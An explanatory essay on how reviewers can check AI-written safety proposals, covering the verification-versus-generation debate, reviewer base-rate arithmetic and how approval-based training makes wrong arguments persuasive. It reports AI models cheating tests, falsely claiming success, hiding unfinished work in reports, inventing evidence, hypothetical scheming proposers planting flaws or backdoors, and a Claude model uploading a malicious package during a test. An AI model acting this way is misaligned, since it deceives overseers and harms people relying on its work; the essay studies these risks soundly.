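# Checking safety proposals written by AI: what can be verified and what must be trusted

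## What an AI-written safety proposal is and what checking it involves

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their users and developers want. "Alignment" refers to a system's motives, not its skill or morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned system may be too incompetent to do what its user asks, and that a system that faithfully runs a phishing campaign for a scammer is aligned with the scammer. Researchers devise training methods, test models for deception and other faults, and try to work out what the results imply for future models.

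AI systems now do a good deal of safety work, including writing safety proposals. A safety proposal is a method, test or plan meant to make an AI system safe, together with the argument that it works. The AI system that wrote the proposal is the proposer, and the person or other AI system that judges it is the reviewer.

Suppose a proposer recommends retraining a chatbot on two thousand new example conversations so that it stops deceiving people. The proposal includes code, test scores from before and after retraining, and a few pages arguing that the improvement will last once millions of people use the chatbot. A reviewer can run the code and repeat the tests, so the claims about the code and scores are checkable claims, meaning that a proof, a test or an inspection can settle them without relying on the proposer's word. No check available before release can settle whether the improvement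 will last, so a developer who releases the chatbot relies on a trusted claim.

### What AI systems already contribute

AI has so far contributed mostly code and experimental labour to safety research. Jan Leike heads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that people still wrote most of the team's research code by hand in January 2025, and that Claude wrote almost all of it by the end of the year. Claude also ran standard experiments mostly unaided and did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. It carried out audits too, in which one AI system tries to draw another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep these tools. This account comes from a developer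 describing its own product, though Transformer reports that OpenAI has also used language models to monitor and interpret other models.

Later proposals have included training methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that repairs safety faults in other models with very little human help. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had proposed training methods against ten kinds of alignment failure.

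Written arguments about whether a whole system is safe are further behind. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute study them as "overall safety assessments", which are final estimates, based on all the evidence, of how likely a system is to be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches an early stage of automation in which people still put the assessment together, partly from AI-generated evidence. Later in this scenario, agents increasingly write the assessment, and it gradually shifts towards concepts that people don't recognise.

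Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes between running experiments, conceptual work (what to aim for and how to measure it), and direct work on making a particular model better behaved. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for what AI systems can currently do.

### Why developers plan to delegate more

The plan goes back to 2022, when Leike worked at OpenAI. He proposed building an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, which would then help align its more capable successors. This was a smaller goal than fully solving alignment, and he called it a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would also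 let a field short of researchers get more research done by buying computing power.

In the April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that this is the better target. If people could on their own build an aligned superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability), they could also build an aligned researcher of roughly human level, which is no harder. But they may be able to build only the researcher. On this argument, they lose nothing by aiming for the researcher first. Carlsmith grants that both routes might fail, because people may be unable to build even the researcher, or the researcher may be unable to build an aligned superintelligence. Leike had already acknowledged a different drawback, which is that much of the daily work in alignment research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so a system that speeds up alignment research will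 probably speed up machine-learning research too.

OpenAI took up the idea in 2023. Its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, aimed to align superintelligence within four years by first building a trustworthy human-level AI alignment researcher (AXRP, episode *24*, 2023). The team has since collapsed, but in 2026 Leike restated the goal at Anthropic as a model that matches his team at alignment research and that the team trusts more than itself to do the research well. By November of that year, frmsaul described using AI to speed up safety research as the laboratories' main alignment strategy in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026).

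Much of the motive for having AI write safety proposals is speed. If AI labour drives the development of more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, Carlsmith expects those people to run out of time. According to *AI #193*, a newsletter of November 2026, Anthropic warned in a revised version of the filing it needs to sell shares to the public that AI may imminently and dramatically accelerate its progress.

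In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents works with human researchers to gather evidence about whether the next generation is safe. If the overall safety assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new agents, and they help assess their own successors. An assessment that wrongly passes a generation therefore puts those agents to work assessing the next one. The human researchers' role becomes something like that of a funding body, which reads what its grantees submit and decides what to fund next.

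Developers can delegate research in this way without giving up control of it. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good, and he stresses that an automated researcher can operate far short of that point. People disagree about whether developers will stop before reaching it. *Being Against Handoverism*, a December 2026 essay, reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research has warned about hand-off and that Leike denies he favours letting AI systems take charge.

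### Examining the output and examining the process

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced the work. Carlsmith's example is a string theory textbook, whose accuracy a reader can judge by following the derivations or by asking who wrote it and how thorough the peer review was. For a safety proposal, output-focused evaluation means reading the argument, running the code and repeating the experiments. Process-focused evaluation means studying how the AI's developer trained it, how the AI behaves on problems with known answers, and what researchers can see of its internal workings.

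In practice people mix the two, often without noticing. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence. How much inspecting an output proves depends on what the inspector knows about its source.

AI proposers cause trouble even when they have no hidden aims. A scientist reviewing a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so the review only needs to catch honest mistakes. There is less reason to think this of current AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they plainly have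 not. He adds that this happens mostly on larger and harder tasks, and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks with no solution. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case because the model cannot succeed honestly, and newer models have since been released. Still, a reviewer cannot assume that an AI has earned the same good faith as human colleagues.

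Process-focused evaluation of an AI system means predicting how it will behave where nobody can grade its output. Carlsmith illustrates this with physics problems at three levels of difficulty, of which people can grade only the lower two. They train the system on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level three, provided it is not manipulating the test.

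### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

How much a reviewer can verify by examining the output depends on the kind of task. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical theorem, has clear criteria of success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right, yet people almost always answer correctly. Fuzziness alone therefore doesn't make a task hard to review.

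Checking becomes difficult on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One of their examples is judging how much an experiment on a model organism (a small model that researchers have deliberately given some fault) reveals about a far more capable system. Hiring more reviewers would help if their errors were random, because the errors would tend to cancel, but it doesn't help when they all err in the same direction.

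The evidence that people lean the same way on such questions is historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, although little evidence supported it. Whole fields can certainly go wrong together, but that doesn't mean alignment researchers are wrong about any given experiment, and the argument includes no direct measurement of how often they are.

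The paper does show why alignment involves so many such judgements. Researchers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a system will act harmfully once deployed, which they can't observe beforehand. They instead use proxy measures, which stand in for the safety property of interest, such as scores on honesty tests or readings of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge what those measures imply. Work that looks clear-cut also involves smaller judgements. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find faults has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario, and how to present what it found.

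Leike draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar facts. He concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its research on overseeing AI work for much of 2025. But he thinks automation can go ahead without that progress, because several areas of alignment research now have usable measures and decisions that require research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. frmsaul, who is keen to hand measurable tasks to AI systems, notes that people must still decide which measures are worth improving and why. Months of automated work can depend on that decision even if it takes only an afternoon, so the time spent on such decisions may be a poor guide to their importance.

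### Three ways to fail

AI systems and their human colleagues may search for a safety method and fail to find one. This is a setback, but everybody knows the search failed, so the developer can hold the next model back.

A scheming proposer, meaning one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, might sabotage the work by planting flaws in its proposals or withholding its best ideas. To defend against this, a reviewer must assume that the proposer is an adversary who knows the reviewer's weaknesses.

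Finally, a proposal can look sound but contain a flaw that the proposer did not intend and the reviewer did not see. The developer then deploys a dangerous system, sincerely believing it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues set the other two failures aside to concentrate on this one, which is also the main concern here. This failure can occur even if the AI is not scheming. The flaw may lie in a single result, or in how someone combined results that were each correct.

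### Why trial and error does not come to the rescue

Science has always produced convincing mistakes, and it has mostly survived them. Physicists eventually gave up the aether because of Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Nobody had to judge correctly the first time, because later results exposed the error and it did little harm in the meantime. This process of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

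In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, a colleague of Bowkis at the AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving an untested drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but the result may not carry over to the body. Griffin argues that this trade-off is worse for alignment than for work on more capable AI, which has tolerable options all along the range. For example, a developer that wants an AI system to make money can let it trade with pretend funds, then with real ones, and absorb some losses. For alignment, the direct experiment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and watch what happens. The safe substitutes, such as asking human evaluators whether the research looks good, are poor guides to whether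 it is good.

Carlsmith makes the same comparison from the developer's side. A company loses time and starts again when a flawed idea ruins a training run, but it may not get a second attempt if the argument that was supposed to prevent a catastrophe is flawed.

A milder version has already happened. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection live. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had audited its models before release and found milder forms of the same recklessness, but it acknowledges that the audits gave no warning of misalignment this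 severe. None of the audits had included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic's first search missed it and the company found it only in August.

No AI-written proposal was at fault in that episode, and the outcome partly supports the optimists, because the damage was limited and Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour. Trial and error still works while the errors are survivable. How long they stay survivable depends partly on whether models improve in small steps or in jumps, which Griffin leaves open. If the steps are small, a faulty safety method has a fair chance of failing first on a system too weak to do irreparable harm, but after a jump, the first system to expose the fault could be one that nobody can stop.

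## Whether judging an argument is easier than producing one

Delegating safety research to AI makes most sense if people can recognise a good proposal that they could not have written. Leike was counting on this when he suggested the idea in 2022, and he defended the idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). One of his five reasons for optimism there is that evaluation (judging a piece of work) is easier than generation (producing it). If this holds for alignment research, a small team can supervise far more research than it could carry out, but otherwise delegating mostly gives the team more documents to read.

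### Problems that are quick to check

The clearest examples come from computer science. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but one multiplication checks a proposed answer in a split second. Sudoku, an example from Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, has the same asymmetry on a small scale. The solver has to try many candidates, while the checker only has to read the rows, columns and boxes.

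NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of problems it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, as opposed to 2ⁿ. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

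In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to drawing general lessons from the belief that P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief means that some easily checked problems are harder to solve than to check. It doesn't imply that alignment proposals are easy to check.

Leike argued mostly from everyday examples. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and managers judge employees in a fraction of the time the job takes. His most precise figures are for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers together spend about 12 hours on it. In an experiment on the review process, committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

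Much of that agreement could arise by chance. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, because they may like the same flawed papers. Leike limits his own conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, which means winning reviewers' approval.

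Leike also lists exceptions. Signing your name is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Shoppers can compare phones, but they can't measure what is in a nutritional supplement, and products that lack their claimed benefits often flood that market. Checking is also harder when someone wants to deceive the reviewer. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour) in another model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Leike adds that if reviewers are afraid to run code before checking it, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

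### The halting counterexample

Wentworth's counterexample, in which verification is harder than generation, is the halting problem. Some programs eventually stop, or "halt", while others run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

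Several commenters thought the comparison unfair, because the author needs to produce only one program while the verifier has to handle every program that anyone could write. A reviewer who receives the one-line program can see immediately that it halts, because it contains no loops. One commenter compared this with ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a reviewer can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

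The reviewer can also ask the author to show the working. One commenter gave the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Making one takes a single multiplication, as in Cook's example, but confirming that a huge number is a semiprime is very hard unless the author supplies the two factors. Leike would also require AI systems that do research to show their working. If a model writes code that depends on its intuition that some number is prime, and can give no evidence, he thinks people should throw the code away. This means they will also throw away some code that works.

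Wentworth replied that sending back unclear cases stops working once the author searches for cases that look clear but aren't, because these mislead the reviewer about what is obvious. He also argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence. The commenter answered that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That may be enough for a contractor who expects many inspections and loses the contract when one goes badly, but not for a single safety argument on which an irreversible decision depends.

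The commenter's case was stronger for flaws that somebody else points out. Finding a security hole in a large program is hard because an attacker can hide it anywhere, but confirming one that someone has already found is usually easy. As evidence he cited the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He had looked at some of the results and thought lay readers could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice the cases that remain convincing after an explanation, so not having seen any proves little. The commenter replied that software allows an independent test, since whoever claims to have found a hole can attack the system.

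This still leaves the reviewer without a reason to approve anything. As another participant pointed out, fixing each flaw that an AI reports never shows that none remain. A working attack proves that a hole exists, but there is usually no equally short proof that there are no holes. Similarly, reading a plan doesn't easily establish that it contains no hidden message. Safety proposals often depend on such negative claims, for instance that a model will not deceive its users in any situation it meets. Good criticism therefore helps reviewers reject bad proposals more than it helps them certify good ones.

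The halting example shows that checking isn't always easier than producing, but it doesn't show that checking is harder for the proposals developers will receive. Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost any question about what a program does, doesn't show this either. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, agreed in a comment on Leike's essay that developers need not judge an arbitrary AI. They can try to design a particular one with the properties they want.

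### The exchange under Leike's proposal

In 2022 Wentworth, Leike and Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, argued about alignment research itself under *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum post linking to Leike's proposal. Wentworth began with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. If developers select AI-written proposals that look promising to a reviewer, they also select for ones that fool the reviewer.

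Christiano thought the difference in difficulty between judging work and producing it depended on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it, often without a formal statement of what they are looking for. The gap is small in some other fields, which rest on complicated judgements. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches.

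Wentworth explained the pattern by arguing that evaluation is easy where researchers have already found precise formulations of the things they care about, and that alignment research doesn't yet have them for its central concepts. Christiano replied that recognising a good formulation is also much easier than inventing one. In his view, Wentworth had shown that doing so takes work, but not that it takes as much work as inventing one. When an AI writes the proposal, a reviewer might therefore accept a new definition of "honest" that nobody on the team would have thought of, but would still have to judge whether it is the right one.

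Leike and others argued that if people could not evaluate alignment proposals, human researchers would have the same problem with each other's work, because nobody could tell when a colleague had found a solution. Critics replied that reviewers of human work can also rely on the author's good faith.

One commenter worried that people accept proposals too readily, and gave cryptography as an example of a field where convincing informal arguments have hidden flaws. He guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes a cipher good. Much of that effort went into discovering attacks such as differential cryptanalysis, which studies how small changes to a message alter its encrypted form. Even now nobody has proved AES secure. He added that formalising an argument doesn't remove the problem, since someone still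 has to judge informally how the formal terms relate to what people care about.

Christiano had no doubt that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than devising it. He thought many of the famous failures had fairly obvious gaps, which people would have fixed if labour had been cheap. He and the commenter were partly counting different things, since Christiano compared judging a cipher with designing it, while the commenter's estimate included the decades in which the field learned how to judge ciphers. A reviewer of alignment proposals has to judge the proposal and also learn how to judge such proposals, because the field is young and its list of known attacks is probably short.

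### Counting persuasive proposals

Another participant illustrated the danger with hypothetical numbers. A string of 10,000 bits (zeros and ones) can hold a couple of hundred words. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ of all the possible strings of that length are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. Then only one promising proposal in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, is correct. A system that picks promising proposals at random will in practice never find a correct one. To find one reliably, it needs another "100 bits of selection towards truth", where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising can't supply those bits.

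Wentworth made the same argument about ten-page documents, without the figures. To be good as well as look good, a document must meet an additional, complicated condition. In a very large space of possibilities, each such condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially.

Somebody asked whether those 2²⁰⁰ proposals would survive a week of study by a top researcher. The reply was that longer study would reduce the number, perhaps from 2³⁰⁰ for the quick ratings that people give during training to 2²⁵⁰ after Christiano had thought for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. On these guesses, wrong proposals would still outnumber right ones by about a million billion to one after five years. All of these exponents are invented, and the conclusion depends entirely on them.

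Christiano objected that the argument ignores how authors produce proposals. It applies equally well to people, since most documents that could persuade a reviewer are wrong, whoever writes them. But human researchers try to solve the problem and then write down what they found, rather than picking at random from the persuasive documents. He thought it more useful to ask what would happen if people delegated the work to a capable person with no conscience. He agreed that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. In a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expected good work to become easier than fooling the reviewer quite quickly, depending on the kind of work.

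Wentworth answered that human authors have an advantage because they can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process as well as the output. Colleagues who learn to explain their thinking can share some of that advantage, because it is harder for a person to fake a train of thought than a conclusion. He doubted that this would carry over to an AI whose thinking is very unlike ours, since it might be easier for such a system to invent reasoning that people can follow than to actually reason that way.

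Christiano's main objection was that, under the counting argument, evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is almost perfect. This seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement, and they did not discuss it further.

Christiano was right that the count can't measure how often a real proposer will be wrong, because that depends on what the proposer is trying to do and how its developer trained it. The count establishes only that a proposer concerned solely with approval has no reason to favor correct proposals.

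One commenter thought developers could avoid the problem by training models to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for proposals that reviewers like, since an imitator would be about as misleading as human researchers already are. This approach has become harder to rely on. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, has become much more important since 2022. He says that several of the early models trained heavily this way cheated on tests or lied, although he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable.

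### How often an approved proposal is sound

In the thread, Leike separated two claims. The weaker is that people with AI assistance can evaluate alignment proposals better than they can produce them with the same assistance, and he was fairly optimistic about this. The stronger is that people can tell all good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. He thought this was unlikely, but he wouldn't rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

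He added that wrongly accepting a proposal matters much more than wrongly rejecting one. A developer who rejects a good proposal can use more computing power and ask for others, but one who accepts a bad proposal may act on it.

A reviewer who correctly judges 90% of sound proposals and 90% of unsound ones can still be wrong about most of the proposals they approve. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound and 950 are unsound. The reviewer accepts 45 of the sound proposals. They also accept 10% of the unsound ones (the false-accept rate), which is another 95. Of the 140 accepted proposals, only 45, or 32%, are sound.

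In general, let *s* be the share of proposals that are sound, *a* the share of sound proposals that the reviewer accepts, and *f* the false-accept rate. The share of accepted proposals that are sound is then

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

Suppose the developer optimises the proposer for approval, and it becomes more persuasive without being right more often. If the false-accept rate rises to 40%, the reviewer accepts 380 unsound proposals along with the same 45 sound ones. To be 90% confident in an accepted proposal, the reviewer could accept at most 5 of the 950 unsound ones.

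| False-accept rate | Sound proposals accepted | Unsound proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45 | 380 | 11% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| about 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 90% |

These inputs are illustrative, not measurements of any real reviewer. The starting share of sound proposals matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If half the proposals were sound to begin with, a 10% false-accept rate would give 90% confidence that an accepted proposal is sound. Christiano's question about how authors produce proposals is relevant here because the answer affects that starting share. A proposer that honestly tries to be right, and often succeeds, raises the share and makes the reviewer's job far easier.

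The arithmetic also supports Leike's preference for strict reviewing, provided that the added strictness screens out a larger share of unsound proposals than of sound ones. A reviewer who accepts only 30% of sound proposals but just 0.1% of unsound ones would let through 15 sound proposals and about one unsound one, so 94% of the accepted proposals would be sound. The developer would have to generate three times as many proposals to end up with as many sound ones, which is affordable if AI labour is cheap. A reviewer who demands more polish may instead screen out a larger share of the sound proposals, since a proposer can supply polish without being right.

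Asking for more proposals can also cause trouble. Leike wondered in his original proposal what the best of a million AI-generated alignment ideas would look like. A reviewer who picks the most convincing of a million may get the best idea, or the one whose flaw is best hidden. Experiments can show which effect is stronger, at least on tasks with known answers, by measuring how optimising for approval changes false-accept rates.

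By the same arithmetic, adding a second reviewer would raise the share of approved proposals that are sound from 32% to 81% if both reviewers had independent 10% false-accept rates, because both would approve only 1% of unsound proposals. If they share exactly the same blind spots and preferences, the second reviewer approves whatever the first did and the share stays at 32%. Most pairs presumably fall somewhere in between, and on hard-to-supervise tasks they may be closer to the second case.

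### Outputs powerful enough to matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no AI output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save them from an AI catastrophe. On this view, even a reviewer who almost never accepted a bad proposal would approve only proposals too weak to help.

Leike offers a possible counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. A theorem-proving AI could find proofs that no human would have found, and a proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules, could confirm them. Leike thinks such a system could speed up alignment research that relies on formal mathematics and find security holes in software. This shows that an output can be very hard to produce but easy to check. But the example refutes the claim only if one of these theorems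 would keep a superintelligence safe, and nobody has produced such a theorem.

Leike's plan, however, needs a long series of modest outputs, not one decisive one. Yudkowsky's claim is a problem for that plan only if the series must include a step that people can't check. One such step might be judging whether a method that works on today's models will work on far more capable ones. Neither Yudkowsky's claim nor Leike's example settles whether reviewers could break that judgement into smaller parts.

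### Poor research as the likelier danger

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth criticized AI control, a line of research that looks for safety measures that work even if an AI is deliberately trying to subvert them. He argued that scheming by the first very useful AI systems accounts for only a small part of the danger, and that most of the danger comes from stronger systems that people build later because they wrongly believe they have solved alignment.

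In the story he considers most typical, a laboratory asks an early AI system how to align superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't. The laboratory can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking disaster, and its researchers have experience only with weaker models. They accept the answer and go ahead.

In some of his variations, the researchers do try to check. In one, they ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, and it produces reassuring arguments with fatal loopholes. He expects this because arguments that sound good to those particular researchers are easier to find than a solution. In another, the AI flatters the researchers by arguing that their favourite ideas will work. In a third, someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it is not scheming, but its answer could still be wrong.

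Developers can test capabilities ideas more safely and directly than safety ideas, as Griffin argued, so they can discard the ones that fail. An AI that does mediocre research in both fields could therefore help build a superintelligence even if its safety work only appeared to make progress.

Wentworth's story is a forecast, and he does not measure how probable each path is. He calls the common estimates of a 2 to 20% chance of successful scheming by early systems "pretty sensible", but argues that most of the danger lies elsewhere. That argument depends on his belief that aligning superintelligence is very hard and that researchers will be poor at recognising a failed attempt. A reader who expects gradual progress, with small failures along the way, has reason to think undetected slop is less likely than he does.

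Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control research, replied that Wentworth had described its limitations reasonably well. But he was not convinced that these limitations meant control should receive less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early AI systems from escaping or sabotaging research was valuable across many possible futures. He also supported work on getting useful research out of AIs that are not scheming, though he considered this a separate problem that may need different techniques.

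Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had identified the crux of their disagreement but had not debated it. He expected scheming in early systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expected the opposite. Neither had made a detailed case for his estimate.

A reviewer needs to guard against both dangers. Suppose that 50 of the 950 unsound proposals in the earlier example were deliberate sabotage, written so well that the reviewer accepted all of them, and that the reviewer still accepted 10% of the other 900. Only 24% of the accepted proposals would then be sound. A perfect defence against scheming would remove all 50 and raise the figure to 33%, but the reviewer would still accept 90 unsound proposals from AIs that were not trying to deceive anyone.

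## How plausible but wrong arguments win approval

Ordinary training can make an AI system good at getting unsound proposals approved, even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like those that score well. This makes the model less likely to repeat mistakes that raters spot, but it doesn't discourage the mistakes they miss, because an answer with an unnoticed mistake scores as well as a correct one.

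Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals, of which 250 contain one error each. In 200 of them the error is easy to see, such as a wrong sum, and a reviewer catches 90% of these. In the other 50 the error is hard to see, such as a badly chosen honesty test, and the reviewer catches 10%. The reviewer therefore catches 185 errors and misses 65.

If training then cuts the easy errors from 200 to 10 and leaves the hard ones unchanged, the reviewer catches 14 errors and misses 46. The training has helped, since fewer flawed proposals get through. But the reviewer now catches only 23% of the errors instead of 74%, and may think the model is more reliable than it is because its work looks clean.

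The harm starts when hard-to-see errors make a proposal look better. A badly chosen honesty test may produce a more impressive score than a good one, so raters prefer the proposal that uses it, and training makes such tests more common. If the hard-to-see errors triple to 150, the reviewer misses 136 errors, about twice as many as before training.

| Stage | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
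| Before training | 185 | 65 |
| Easy errors cut to 10 | 14 | 46 |
| Easy errors cut to 10, hard errors tripled | 24 | 136 |

These numbers are invented. How close a real model comes to the last row depends on how often a hidden flaw makes its work look better and how much of its training relies on human approval.

### What training for approval has done to real models

Wen and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge each of a model's answers, before and after the model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training described above. The training made the answers more convincing but did not make them correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by about 18 points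 on programming problems.

The trained models' mistakes fit the mechanism. On the reading questions, the models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they made fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and their programs became harder to read. Some programs were partly wrong but still passed the tests the evaluators had written. The models were much weaker than current ones and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a careful reviewer would approve a bad proposal today.

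Developers have since added training meant to make models more honest, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks it has not solved the problem. In an April 2026 essay based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, he argues that AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well, especially where checking is hard.

In one case Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published paper. The model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. On large tasks, its final report typically had a long list of completed work, sometimes with check marks, and played down what was missing. The missing parts tended to be the tricky ones, where a failure would have been obvious. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, the model usually answered immediately that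 it had not.

He also found that the reviewers, which were other AI systems, were often gullible. Their ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better.

Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded habits that make work look successful, because graders could not properly check the harder tasks. He doesn't think the models were sabotaging his work, but he admits that he often could not tell whether they were unwilling or unable to do what he asked. He also uses them in an unusual way, running agents unattended for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to see less of this behavior.

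He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. Judging whether a safety method will work on a far more capable system is that kind of task, so a reviewer of safety proposals might see little improvement even if he is right about the general trend.

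### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make mistakes too, and reviewers miss many of them. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research done by AI may be harder to catch.

The best-supported explanation is optimisation pressure, the process already described. Scientists also write for the approval of referees and funders, but training can adjust a model against human ratings far more intensively than a career adjusts a scientist. The pressure could compound if AI systems also designed the measures of success, most of which people currently design. If an agent designed a flawed measure, all later work that tried to improve the score would inherit the flaw.

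AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not make and therefore do not look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file whose name identifies it as a scheming test, which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to catch once somebody has thought of it, because a program can search every file name, and a mistake this strange might attract attention anyway. Leaks that nobody would think to check for are more worrying. Models can sometimes tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so a test's style alone could reveal its origin. How often such mistakes get past reviewers is unknown, and each new model may make new ones.

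The volume of work causes problems even if AI systems make no more errors per paper than people do. A reviewer with fifty papers to read has less time for each one and may be more inclined to accept what the AI produced. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight even when it is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of it by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. A developer can limit this problem by asking for fewer papers or refusing to rely on papers that nobody has read properly, but it would then give up some of the speed that made delegation attractive.

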